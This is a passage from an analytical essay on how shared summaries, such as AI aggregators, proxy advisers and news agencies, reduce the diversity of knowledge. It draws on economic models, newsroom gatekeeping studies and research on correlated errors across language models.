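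Suppose three agents have signals 0, 0 and 3. If they average equally, all of them reach 1 after one round, which is the efficient answer. Now add an aggregator that gives the first two agents a weight of one half each and ignores the third, and set $\beta=\rho=0.5$. The aggregator's first answer is 0, while the agents, who have already averaged once, are at 1. In the next round the agents move halfway toward 0 and the aggregator moves halfway toward 1, so they all reach 0.5 and stay there.

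The whole loss in this example comes from the skewed weights, so it does not illustrate the paper's main result that fast updating is a problem. Slower updating would make this case worse. With $\rho=0.9$, everyone would settle at about 0.17, because the aggregator would take longer to move away from its bad first answer.

### Why fast updating is fragile

The result on speed concerns a designer who doesn't know exactly how people are connected or how much each group uses the system. Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority "island", with more links within islands than between them. They call a set of training weights a robust improvement if it reduces the learning gap for every level of segregation in some range and for every pattern of reliance. They prove that there is a threshold for $\rho$. If the aggregator updates faster than the threshold, essentially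 no set of weights is a robust improvement, but if it updates more slowly, a range of weights is.

The following example uses the paper's formulas. Suppose one island has 200 agents whose signals average 1 and another has 100 agents whose signals average 0, so the efficient answer is 0.67. Links are ten times as likely within an island as between islands. The aggregator's training weights are exactly proportional to island size, at two thirds and one third. The table shows the belief everyone settles on.

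| | Majority's reliance 0.9, minority's 0.1 | Majority's reliance 0.1, minority's 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fast updating ($\rho=0.1$) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Slow updating ($\rho=0.9$) | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Without an aggregator, the consensus is too high because members of the majority mostly hear each other. With a fast-updating aggregator, the consensus is further from 0.67 in both columns than with no aggregator. The island that mostly ignores the aggregator keeps its original view in circulation, and a fast aggregator keeps collecting that view and passing it on. Giving the majority more training weight could fix the left-hand column but would make the right-hand column worse. A slow aggregator stays closer to its first answer, a proportional average of the signals before the network distorted them.

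Even when both islands rely on the aggregator equally, if the majority is twice the size of the minority, any training weight above 80% on the majority makes learning worse than it would be without the aggregator. Extra weight on the minority can help, but when reliance is low, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

All of this assumes that evidence arrives only once, at the start. That makes slow updating look better than it would in practice, because old answers never go out of date. It also makes the loop look stronger, because agents can only exchange what they already have. Agents able to open new primary sources would bring in fresh evidence every round. The model can't show how often they would do so, because it holds each agent's reliance fixed instead of letting it respond to accuracy or to the resources that reading requires.

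The feedback loop can also run through text that people write. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which simulates AI-written pages feeding later answers, gives the example of a person who gets a list of films from ChatGPT and writes an article unaided, and notes that AI detectors won't flag the article.

### One global aggregator or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a global aggregator with local ones, such as a community newspaper or a specialised model. There are now two topics, and each island has first-hand information about only one. Each local aggregator trains only on the island that knows its topic, and that island relies on it more than the other island does. Local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with a single global aggregator worsens learning on at least one topic.

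The reason is clearest in the paper's normalisation, where informed agents' signals average 1 and uninformed agents start at 0. The final belief about a topic then equals the influence of the island that knows about it. A global aggregator applies the same training weights to both topics, so the two islands' influences add up to 1. If the belief about the first topic ends at 0.7, the belief about the second ends at 0.3. The influences also add up to 1 with no aggregator. Local aggregators bring both beliefs closer to 1 than they would be with no aggregator, so the two beliefs total more than 1, and no global aggregator can match them on both topics.

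The theorem's assumption that the weights are the same for every topic is doubtful for AI agents. A search system chooses sources separately for each query, so it can favour the transport authority on bus lanes and a hospital on medicine. The theorem seems more relevant to a service that ranks websites largely by general reputation. The theorem also represents ignorance as a belief of zero, whereas an agent that finds nothing can report that.

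Some experimental evidence supports keeping several aggregators. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models, then retrained the models ten times on their pooled output and measured how well they predicted real text. A single model did best only in the first few rounds, when its larger share of the data was an advantage. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. Mixing in 10% original text each round helped, but diversity had a larger effect. These models were tiny by today's standards, with at most about 350 million parameters, and they were retraining on text rather than looking it up. But in the experiments with larger models, a single model deteriorated faster, so it isn't obvious that the problem goes away with size.

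### When the middle is cheaper than the whole

In the models so far, nobody chooses between reading an original and reading a summary. Peterson (2024) models that choice in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. Knowledge collapse occurs when the range of knowledge that people can reach in practice shrinks over time. This includes the loss of knowledge that is still in an archive but that nobody thinks is worth looking up.

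Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a random draw from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI draw that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge. People earn more when their draw moves public knowledge closer to the true distribution, as an inventor profits from a patent, and they use the results of past rounds to estimate what each kind of draw is worth. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that current public knowledge is all there is.

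If AI draws cost the same as full ones, public knowledge ends up 0.09 from the truth, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This distance rises to 0.22 with a 20% discount on AI draws and to 0.40 with a 50% discount, and rare ideas disappear first.

Three changes to the model shrink the effect. If people learn quickly what rare knowledge is worth, some of them pay for it, which can offset even a large discount. If the AI draws leave out only very rare ideas, little is lost. And without new generations, public knowledge loses its tails but doesn't keep getting worse. Peterson suggests that the generations could also stand for layers of AI, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited pages, in which case the process could take days instead of decades.

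The result depends on the summary being cheaper than the original and leaving out the tails. Falling prices weaken the first condition for only some agents. An extract that cuts 95% of the text costs about a twentieth as much to read as the original. If the price per token falls tenfold, that ratio stays the same, but the saving shrinks to a tenth. An agent that weighs the saving against the extra value of the original should eventually switch to originals. An agent with a fixed token limit won't, because twenty extracts still take up only as many tokens as one original.

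A bigger difficulty is that people in Peterson's model find out how much their draws contributed, while agents usually don't find out what a summary left out. An agent that reads a summary without the caveat about evening buses has no sign that anything is missing in most cases, so it can't learn that the original was worth more. This resembles the version of the model in which people barely update their estimates, where collapse is worst.

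*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) attributes the harm to lost effort rather than lost tails. People who work hard on their own problems also add a little to everyone's general knowledge. An AI agent that gives good advice on a particular problem removes the reason for that effort, so general knowledge suffers. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the model reports that modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit, but the harm outweighs the benefit when agentic AI is very accurate. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, learning and knowledge can decline together.

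A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), accepts that people who stop making the effort leave others worse off. But it objects that the collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which the model's paper doesn't measure. It also calls the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend. This second objection matters for reading too, because an agent adds to the common stock of knowledge if it checks a summary against the originals and publishes what it finds, but not if it keeps its findings in a private chat.

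Rogers' paradox, an older puzzle about copying, gives a clearer prediction about how the effort of learning matters. People in a changing world can learn for themselves or copy others with less effort. The more people copy, the more outdated the copied knowledge becomes, so copying spreads until copiers do no better than learners, and the option to copy leaves the population no better off on average. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could also learn from an AI system tracking the population's average. The paradox held except when people could override the AI by learning for themselves after a copied answer failed. If copiers do only as well as learners, making learning easier benefits everyone, including those who never read an original. Falling effort to read originals should therefore help, provided somebody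 still reads them.

### When agents want to match each other

Reading more does not always benefit an agent, even when it takes little effort. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large population in which everyone sees the same public signal and also has a private one. Each agent wants its action to be close to both the truth and everyone else's actions. Investors are an example, since a share's price depends partly on what others think it is worth.

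Let $r$, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching others. Let $A$ and $B$ be the precision of the public and private signals, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. In equilibrium, each agent gives the public signal a weight of

$$w=\frac{A}{A+(1-r)B}$$

If the signals are equally precise and agents don't care about matching, the weight on the public signal is 0.5, which gives the most accurate estimate. With $r=0.75$, the weight rises to 0.8. Each agent is acting rationally, because the public signal is also the best guide to what the others will do. But in this model one agent's gain from matching is another's loss, so the group benefits only from closeness to the truth.

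A more precise public signal can therefore do harm. The average squared error is

$$\frac{A+(1-r)^2B}{\big(A+(1-r)B\big)^2}$$

With $r=0.75$, $B=1$ and no public signal, this is 1. Adding a public signal with precision 0.125 raises it to 1.33. It returns to 1 at a precision of 0.5, and the public signal helps only at higher precisions.

Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the harmful cases are very special. The algebra supports this, since increasing the public signal's precision does harm only if $r$ is above one half and private signals are more than $1/\big((2r-1)(1-r)\big)$ times as precise as the public one, a threshold that is never below eight. Svensson also points out that a public signal as precise as the private ones is better than none.

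The model requires agents to have a strong desire to match others, and most research agents have no obvious reason for one. An agent that reports on a bus lane, for example, gains nothing from agreeing with other agents. Trading agents do have a reason, as do agents whose developers reward answers that agree with other models' answers. For these agents, making it easier to read originals has a mixed effect, because more precise private information always improves the outcome but also makes it more likely that an imprecise shared summary does harm. Morris and Shin add that when private information has less effect on what agents do, agents have less reason to obtain it.

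### Shared advice for shareholders

A large fund may own shares in thousands of companies and have a vote at each one. Researching every proposal is expensive, so many funds pay a proxy adviser, a firm that sells voting advice to many shareholders at once. Proxy advice is one of the closest industry parallels to the shared summary. In a working paper, Malenko and Malenko (2016) put the market share of one adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), at 61% and that of another, Glass Lewis, at 36%.

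In *Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Malenko (2019) ask whether selling voting advice to shareholders improves decisions. In their model, the adviser is honest and all shareholders want the company to do well. Each shareholder can pay for its own research, buy the adviser's recommendation, or vote at random.

A shareholder's vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If independent research and advice cost the same, a shareholder may buy the advice just because it is slightly more accurate, even if many others already follow it. Another independent vote would help the group more, because everyone who follows the adviser makes the same mistakes. No shareholder takes this into account, so advice displaces more research than is good for the company.

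The working version has an example with 35 shareholders. Research is right 65% of the time and the advice is right 75% of the time. Doing research costs a shareholder 1.5% of what the shareholder stands to gain from a good proposal. Without an adviser, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research, and by the model's formulas the majority is right about 79% of the time. If the advice costs more than 2.5%, nobody buys it. Between about 1.6% and 2.5%, some buy advice and some do research. Below about 1.6%, nobody does research.

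If the advice costs 1.5%, the same as research, about 22% of shareholders buy it, the rest vote at random, and the majority is right about 70% of the time. Even if the advice were almost free and nearly everyone followed it, the majority would be right 75% of the time, still less often than with no adviser.

Much more accurate advice would reverse the result, but a profit-maximising adviser would then charge too much, and too few shareholders would buy. Cheaper advice can therefore help or harm depending on how good it is, and the Malenkos warn that rules meant to reduce advisers' market power could backfire when the advice is mediocre.

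The result requires research to have a moderate cost. If research were so expensive that nobody would do it even without an adviser, advice would have nothing to displace and could only help. The Malenkos also set aside the case in which research is so cheap that everyone does it when there is no adviser, because it doesn't fit shareholders. It might well fit AI agents. In the example, the cost would have to be below about 0.4%, and the majority would then be right about 97% of the time, so the group would have more to lose if advice displaced research. Cheap research doesn't by itself prevent displacement, because a shareholder will still choose advice that is more accurate and costs no more. Displacement depends on whether originals become cheap relative to summaries, and a fall in the price of tokens reduces the cost of both.

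Real shareholders follow advisers to a considerable extent. A 2019 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance cites an estimate by Malenko and Shen that a negative ISS recommendation on executive pay reduces support by 25 percentage points. This is good evidence that one recommendation can move many votes together, but it doesn't show whether the votes were worse than they would have been without the adviser, which is the question the model raises.

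Advisers may also have reasons to shape the advice they sell. In *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), shareholders differ in how much they care about social goals, and competing advisers tailor their advice to the average investor. This can move the result of a vote away from what fully informed investors would have chosen. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* describes a model in which advisers publish recommendations but sell the detailed reports, and limit and bias the public recommendations to make subscriptions more valuable. A search company that sells cheap extracts and charges extra for full text could have a similar incentive, though the parallel is loose because its customers can switch to a rival if they notice a few bad answers.

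## What news agencies did to newspapers

Newspapers relied on shared summaries long before shareholders did. A news agency, or wire service, sends reporters to an event, condenses what they file, and supplies the same text to every subscriber. Subscribers can print it whole, cut it, rewrite it or ignore it. Newspapers set up the first agencies together in the 1830s and 1840s to make foreign reporting cheaper, as Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*. A small paper could then carry news from Paris or Washington without employing a reporter there.

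Customers still own some agencies, including the German agency dpa, which has 173 shareholders. German journalists may reuse agency reports without checking them further, according to *Kritische Infrastruktur für den Journalismus* (Meißner, Vogler and colleagues, 2024). This saves newsrooms a lot of time, but many of them can then publish the same false report without checking it.

### What one editor threw away

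For a week in February 1949, the wire editor of a morning paper in the American Midwest kept every dispatch he rejected and, after each shift, wrote his reason on each one. He did this at the request of the researcher David Manning White, who called him "Mr. Gates". Three agencies sent the editor about 12,000 column inches of news that week, and he used roughly a tenth.

In *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, White (1964) concluded that the choice of news is highly subjective. The editor's notes support this, with comments such as "He's too Red" and "don't care for suicide stories". When all three agencies sent a cardinal's complaint about press coverage of a trial, the editor rejected it three times, twice as propaganda.

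But in White's own tally, 640 of the 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories were mostly about having no space left or getting the story too late. A story with a good chance of making the front page at eight in the evening might not get into the paper at all at eleven. An AI agent with a token limit could have a similar problem if it fills its context with the first few documents it opens.

Other researchers later compared the mix of news the same editor printed with the mix the agencies sent him. They sorted the news into seven categories, such as crime, labour and politics, and ranked the categories by how much the agencies sent and by how much he printed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64. *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* (Whitney and Becker, 1982) reports a correlation of 0.80 in a repeat study of the same man 17 years later. So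 despite his strong personal dislikes, the editor had printed something close to the agencies' mix. The 0.64 correlation is weak evidence by itself, since two random orderings of seven categories agree at least that well about 7% of the time.

The evidence from groups of papers is stronger. Gold and Simmons, whose work Whitney and Becker summarise, studied 24 daily papers in Iowa that got all their state, national and foreign news from one Associated Press (AP) circuit. They ranked 13 categories of news by their share of the wire and of each paper. The rankings agreed closely, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.915 out of a maximum of 1.

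Lack of time may explain much of this. Gieber (1956), in *Across the Desk*, interviewed and observed the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin afternoon papers that had only the AP wire. The editors used 51% of its items on average, ranging from 36.7% to 69.4%. Most were in a hurry to get copy to the printers. They relied on the AP's "budget", its daily list of top stories, and when Gieber asked what kinds of news they would emphasise, the overwhelming answer was "none". They had plenty of opinions about the people in the news, but these generally didn't affect what they printed. Gieber concluded that the AP was the real selector of news.

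Mr. Gates received copy from three agencies and could discard nine tenths of it. An editor who has one agency and needs half its output to fill the paper has much less choice, however independent-minded he is.

### The same mix, different stories

Newspapers can have the same mix of categories without printing the same stories. Suppose a wire carries 50 political stories and 50 crime stories, and each of five papers prints ten of each. All five papers match the wire's mix exactly, yet no two of them need to share a story.

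Guido Stempel compared the wire stories in six small Michigan dailies in a 1959 study that Whitney and Becker also describe. Only eight of 764 stories ran in all six papers, and overall agreement was 31%. In a later study of 21 big-city papers, Stempel found that they used 22% of AP items on average. The share varied little by origin, at 22% for stories from Washington, 20% for those from elsewhere in the United States and 24% for those from abroad.

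In the terms used earlier, diversity across these papers was low for topics and fairly high for items. Which of the two matters depends on whether the concern is missing coverage or shared error. If the AP sends little labour news, readers everywhere get little of it, whichever stories their editors pick. But a mistake in one labour story will reach only the towns whose editors picked it.

### An experiment with the mix

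Matching proportions could mean that editors follow the wire, or just that wire editors and newspaper editors have the same idea of what news is. Whitney and Becker tried to tell which was true by changing what the wire offered. In May 1979 they gave 46 editors in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio (29 from newspapers and 17 from television stations) two files of 98 news items and asked them to choose 21 from each. The editors saw only opening paragraphs, printed on cards, much as an agent often sees only a snippet before it decides what to open.

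One file had 14 items in each of seven categories. The other had an unequal mix modelled on what Mr. Gates had received in the repeat study, ranging from 5 items on labour to 24 on international affairs. Five journalism staff had rated every item so that the two files could be matched for newsworthiness within each category. About half the editors started with each file, and the order made no significant difference.

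| Category | Share of picks, equal file | Share of items, unequal file | Share of picks, unequal file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| International | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

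Categories that made up more of the unequal file tended to get more of the picks from it, with a correlation of 0.71. Political news took 9.7% of the picks from the equal file, where it was a seventh of the stories, and 21.7% from the unequal file, where it was a fifth. The exception was international news, which made up nearly a quarter of the unequal file but only 13.4% of the picks. It was also picked least from the equal file. The correlation for the other six categories is 0.97.

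Editors did not restore the usual mix when they chose from the equal file, which suggests that they did not simply share the agencies' news values. The correlation between the usual mix and their picks from that file was −0.41, which is not statistically significant. The two sets of picks were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Whitney and Becker concluded that newsrooms accept the wire's proportions uncritically.

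That conclusion, or at least the word "uncritically", is open to doubt because the correlation of 0.71 rests on only seven points and the reported significance level of 0.037 corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.07.

The larger problem is that an editor can reproduce a file's mix without considering it. Someone who drew 21 cards blindfolded would, on average, match the mix of either file. The editors clearly weren't choosing at random, because their picks from the equal file ranged from 8.7% to 22.2% per category. But they may have applied the same fixed tastes to whatever was available. To test this, we can predict their picks from the unequal file by multiplying each category's popularity in the equal file by its number of items in the unequal one. The prediction has a correlation of about 0.72 with the actual picks, so it matches them as well as the wire's mix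 does.

The editors may still have followed the wire's mix to some extent. In five of the seven categories, their actual picks were closer to the wire's share than to the share predicted from fixed tastes. Newspaper and television editors also differed from each other when choosing from the equal file, but chose almost identically from the unequal one, except in human interest and national news. Whitney and Becker had allowed for such a result before they ran the test, reasoning that editors might follow a mix that looks normal and rely on their own judgment when it doesn't.

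Either way, whoever decides the supply has a large effect on what gets printed. The difference matters mainly for remedies. If editors treat the proportions as a signal of what is important, hiding the proportions or warning editors about them would help. If they simply choose from what is there, only a different supply will help.

The experiment also supports Stempel's point about individual stories. In the equal file, only seven of the 98 items got votes from at least half the editors.

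### Tracing the text

Once archives were digital, researchers could compare the wording of articles with that of agency dispatches. Boumans and colleagues did this for Dutch news throughout 2014, comparing 119,452 items from the national agency ANP with 247,161 articles from three newspapers, their websites and the news site Nu.nl. They left out opinion, lifestyle and regional sections. They counted an article as based on the agency if its wording was similar enough to that of an ANP item from the same day or the two days before.

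By this measure, 75% of the articles on Nu.nl came from the agency, the highest share of any outlet. The average was 68% for the four websites and 23% for the three printed papers, which ranged from 12% for the popular *De Telegraaf* to 48% for the free paper *Metro*. On the newspapers' websites, journalists had usually shortened the dispatch and changed a word or two at most. Nu.nl rewrote the agency's text more than the other sites did. The figures for two of the websites cover only free articles, so they may overstate the sites' reliance on the agency if the papers kept their own reporting behind a paywall.

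Heavy use of an agency makes papers alike only if they use the same dispatches. *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* (Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2018) tested this for political news in five Dutch papers. It used a low similarity threshold to identify articles about the same event and a high one to identify full or partial copies. In print, about 31% of articles covered an event that the news agency ANP had already reported, but only about 9% were copies. Online, at the four papers that subscribed to ANP, 50% to 75% were copies.

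For each article that matched an ANP item, they then checked whether another paper had used the same item. The overlap was below 30% for most pairs of printed papers and never much above 40%. If about 31% of a paper's political articles match ANP items, and another paper shares 30% of those, the agency gives the two papers only about 9% of their political coverage in common. Print editors were still choosing different stories, as in Michigan.

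However, the overlap among the websites of three of the papers was above 90%. One company owned all three, and a central editorial board had managed their general online news since 2011. The shared agency therefore accounts for only part of this similarity, because the papers had also begun to share the editors who chose their stories.

The fifth paper, *NRC Handelsblad*, had cancelled its ANP subscription in 2010, and its copying fell sharply. But ANP had still reported many of the same events first. Similarity of content can't show whether the paper followed ANP through its rivals' websites or ANP was just faster to report events that everybody was going to cover.

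### Is a third of the news original, or two thirds?

The best-known estimate of copying comes from *The Production of Information in an Online World*, for which Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected everything that the main French news outlets published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents. They grouped articles about the same event and searched each one for passages that had already appeared in the group. On average, about 36% of an article's text was original. About a fifth of articles were entirely original, while more than half were at least 80% copied. In a quarter of cases, a second outlet covered a new story within four minutes.

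Such copying sometimes starts with a newspaper rather than the agency. In October 2013, *Le Monde* revealed that the US National Security Agency had collected millions of French phone records. The French agency AFP, which had advance notice, sent out a dispatch within a minute, and 75% of its text came from *Le Monde*. Half an hour later, the radio station RTL published an article that was 81% AFP text. Eventually, 52 outlets published 119 articles on the story, according to an earlier draft by Cagé and colleagues (2016). Most of them named *Le Monde*, although across the whole dataset, outlets that copied another source named it in only about 8% of cases.

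Other studies report very different figures. Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, compared a month of articles from leading British and American outlets in 2017 with the output of four agencies. He classified 70.1% of the text as original and 27.3% as agency copy. Meißner and colleagues counted labels such as agency names and journalists' bylines in 4,150 items from 12 German outlets during one week of October 2021. They found that 29.0% of items came from an agency, 23.8% wholly and 5.2% partly. Šķestere (2025), in *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat*, found that Latvia's national agency prompted 47% of online articles about a local government reform, and that 37% of the content was almost verbatim agency text.

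Countries and years explain some of this variation, but the researchers also counted different things. Suppose a website publishes four articles of equal length:

- Article A is an agency dispatch, printed word for word with the agency's name.
- Article B is a dispatch that a journalist has reworded. It keeps most of the names and nouns but no long run of words, and has no agency label.
- Article C is half pasted from a dispatch and half the site's own reporting, with a label that mentions the agency.
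- Article D is the site's own report of a council meeting that the agency covered the day before.

| What the researcher counts | Articles that count | Share from the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that name an agency | A and C | 50% |
| Articles with mostly the same words as a dispatch | A and B | 50% |
| Articles about an event the agency had already covered | all four | 100% |
| Text copied word for word | A and half of C | 37.5% |

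All of these answers are valid, but they suit different concerns. An auditor concerned with who decides what becomes news should look at events. Article B can spread a factual mistake as easily as article A, so counting only copied text would miss some of that risk.

Labels are the least reliable of the four. Almost a quarter of the German items had no label at all, and dpa's customers don't have to name it. Meißner and colleagues also compared texts and found that 5.4% of the items labelled as staff-written closely matched one of just 242 dpa items. Labels were even less reliable in British papers. In a study cited by Welbers and colleagues, only 1% of articles named an agency as a source, though researchers could trace more than half of the news to one.

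The choice of articles matters at least as much. The French figure covers only stories that attracted more than ten documents, from at least two outlets. In the 2016 draft, these stories made up a third of all documents and 40.4% of all text, and 32% of their text was original. If all the text outside these stories had been original, about 73% of all French online news text would have been original. The true figure must be lower, since some of the excluded articles surely contained copied text. But this upper limit is close to Nicholls's 70.1%, so the two studies may disagree much less than they seem to.

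The French method also counted text that an outlet repeated from its own earlier articles as copied, whereas Nicholls excluded such repeats. Not all the copying was from agencies. AFP was the main source for 27.9% of the French articles that copied from another outlet. Nicholls's method tends to undercount copying because it looks for runs of seven identical words, which a journalist can break up with light rewriting.

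The French restriction to widely covered stories is defensible for studying narrowing, because outlets can't be compared on a story that only one local paper covers. But the result should then be stated as "about a third of the text on widely covered stories is original", which is a weaker claim than "a third of the news is original".

### From the wire to the public

News agencies matter more if the emphasis newspapers give a subject affects how important readers think it is. McCombs and Shaw (1972) tested for this effect during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news available to those voters. The correlation between the media's emphasis on the major issues and the voters' was 0.967.

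They called this effect agenda-setting, meaning influence over which subjects get attention rather than what people think about them. A voter who hears about crime every night may come to see it as a major issue without adopting any particular view of how to reduce it.

Whitney and Becker connect this result to the experiment in Ohio, and together the two give some support to the idea that a few wire editors decide what the public thinks about. But the Chapel Hill correlation can't show which way the influence ran. Editors may have covered the issues that voters already cared about, or events may have driven both. The correlation also compares averages for a whole group, so it would be the same whether every voter had the media's priorities or individual voters had quite different priorities that averaged out to match.

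### A court opens the wire

In the 1940s, American courts considered the power of a shared news source, the Associated Press (AP), in response to a complaint that some papers couldn't get its news. The AP belonged to its member newspapers, and its rules barred them from passing its news to non-members. If an applicant competed with an existing member and that member objected, the applicant had to pay a large sum and win a majority vote of the members. The *Chicago Sun*, a new rival to the *Chicago Tribune*, had tried to join and failed.

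In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these rules violated antitrust law. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the First Amendment assumes the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources". The AP could still choose its members, but it could no longer let them keep out a newspaper for competing with one of them.

The remedy made it easier for a second paper to survive in a city, and that paper might have its own reporters and opinions. But it did so by letting more papers print the same dispatches. The AP's editors still chose what went on the wire, and their mistakes could now reach more readers. A rule letting every AI developer buy access to a dominant search index on equal terms would probably have similar effects. It would stop the index's owner from shutting out rivals, but more agents would come to depend on that index.

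### From newsrooms to AI agents

The supply of material should affect what agents write in almost the same way it affected what newspapers printed, because the effect doesn't depend on agents being trusting or lazy. If eight of the ten results for a question about a bus lane concern the political row over it, an agent that picks three at random will read mostly about the row. An agent with better judgment will choose better sources only if the results include some.

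The variety that survived among printed papers is less certain to carry over to AI agents. Those papers had different readers, deadlines, amounts of space and editors. Many copies of one AI model that send the same query to the same service have few such differences, so they are more like the three Dutch websites with a central board. In practice, though, people ask their agents different questions, which may create some variety, as differences among local readers did for newspapers.

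Some evidence from newspapers also fits the previous section's argument that easier access to originals can reduce reliance on summaries. Meißner and colleagues cite a study by Cazzamatta of German newspapers' coverage of Latin America, in which the share of articles that used agency material fell from 21% in 2000 to 8% in 2014. Cazzamatta attributes the fall to journalists being able to find free sources online. Welbers and colleagues suggest the same reason why Dutch printed papers did not rely more on ANP in 2013 than in 2008, despite severe staff cuts.

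But the internet also gave rise to websites that copied a dispatch in a median of 12 minutes. They had access to the same free sources but lacked the time to use them. An agent with an hour to research a question may behave like the printed papers, but one that must answer in seconds may not, even if the originals cost little.

Readers gave newspapers a further reason to do their own reporting. Cagé and colleagues estimate that, on stories covered by several French outlets, original text made up about a third of what was published but between 45% and 61% of what people read, because articles with more original text attracted more readers. This reward could shrink if people get their news through agents, since someone who reads only an agent's answer might never visit the site that published the reporting or learn its name.

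Unlike Gieber's hurried editors, agents can compare texts quickly. An agent that found the 119 articles on the phone records could check them for shared passages and see that many repeated *Le Monde*, instead of treating them as 119 confirmations. Nicholls's method suits this task, and he has published the code. The method would miss thoroughly reworded copies, though, and AI systems can reword text far more easily than journalists can.

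The biggest difference between a news agency and a search extract or AI-written answer is that the agency does much of the reporting itself, so its dispatch is often a primary source as well as a shared summary. Boumans and colleagues warn that if the Dutch agency ANP collapsed, Dutch news sites would lose a large part of their content. A search extract or AI-written answer normally adds no reporting. An AI agent that skips it and reads the originals spends more time and money but loses no facts, so AI agents can more realistically do without the intermediary than newspapers could.

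A news agency also sends every subscriber the same words, but two agents that ask about the bus lane in different ways may get different sentences from the same page. A mistake in one sentence may then reach only one of the agents, though both still depend on the same index and the same model to select sentences.

These studies measured topics and wording, and only McCombs and Shaw questioned readers. Two people can read the same dispatch and draw opposite conclusions. Researchers can more easily test whether AI agents do so, by giving many models the same question and comparing their answers.

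## Laboratory tests of whether separate AI agents err together

If a thousand AI agents give the same wrong answer, there are three likely explanations. Their models may have learned the same mistake in training, either because the agents all run on one model or because different models learned from much the same text. The agents may have read the same source, or they may have read one another's answers. Each cause needs a different remedy. Giving agents different documents may do little to correct a mistake in the model they share, and a new model may not help agents that copy whichever answer appears first.

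An experiment can isolate one explanation by ruling out the other two or holding them fixed. Researchers have done this fairly often for shared models and for agents that read one another, but rarely for shared sources, the explanation that matters most for shared summaries.

### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. The models answered separately, so they couldn't copy from each other. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture,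 and also between accurate models that had neither in common.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because question writers often make one wrong option more tempting than the others. People who took the same tests would probably also pick the same wrong answers more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models look as if they erred together, because they would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

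The same study simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked one of the available models at random and interviewed the top quarter of that model's ranking. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had ranked applicants at random. This comparison also exaggerates the role of shared error, since 20 excellent judges would agree about who was unqualified.

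These models are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several from the past year, such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Z.AI's GLM 5.2. The models answered 305 multiple-choice questions from memory, with no web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. So shared error has not obviously faded as models have improved, although one set of legal questions can't establish a trend.

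Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the four most accurate formed a cluster even though four different companies made them. High accuracy alone explains much of this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must give the same answer to at least 80% of the questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

### A hard question or a shared misconception

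Agents can fail together because a question is hard and most of them guess, or because they share a misconception and most of them believe the same wrong answer. Suppose 100 agents answer a four-option question, and 40 get it right in either case.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shared misconception | 40 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

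On the hard question, the correct answer wins the vote by 40 to 20, even though most agents are wrong. With the misconception, a wrong answer wins by 50 to 40, and a larger group would make that result more certain. Recording only whether each agent was right would show 40% accuracy in both cases.

The same applies to repeated answers from one model. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of answers per question grows, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. Yes-or-no questions don't show whether errors come from guessing or misconception, because there is only one wrong answer.

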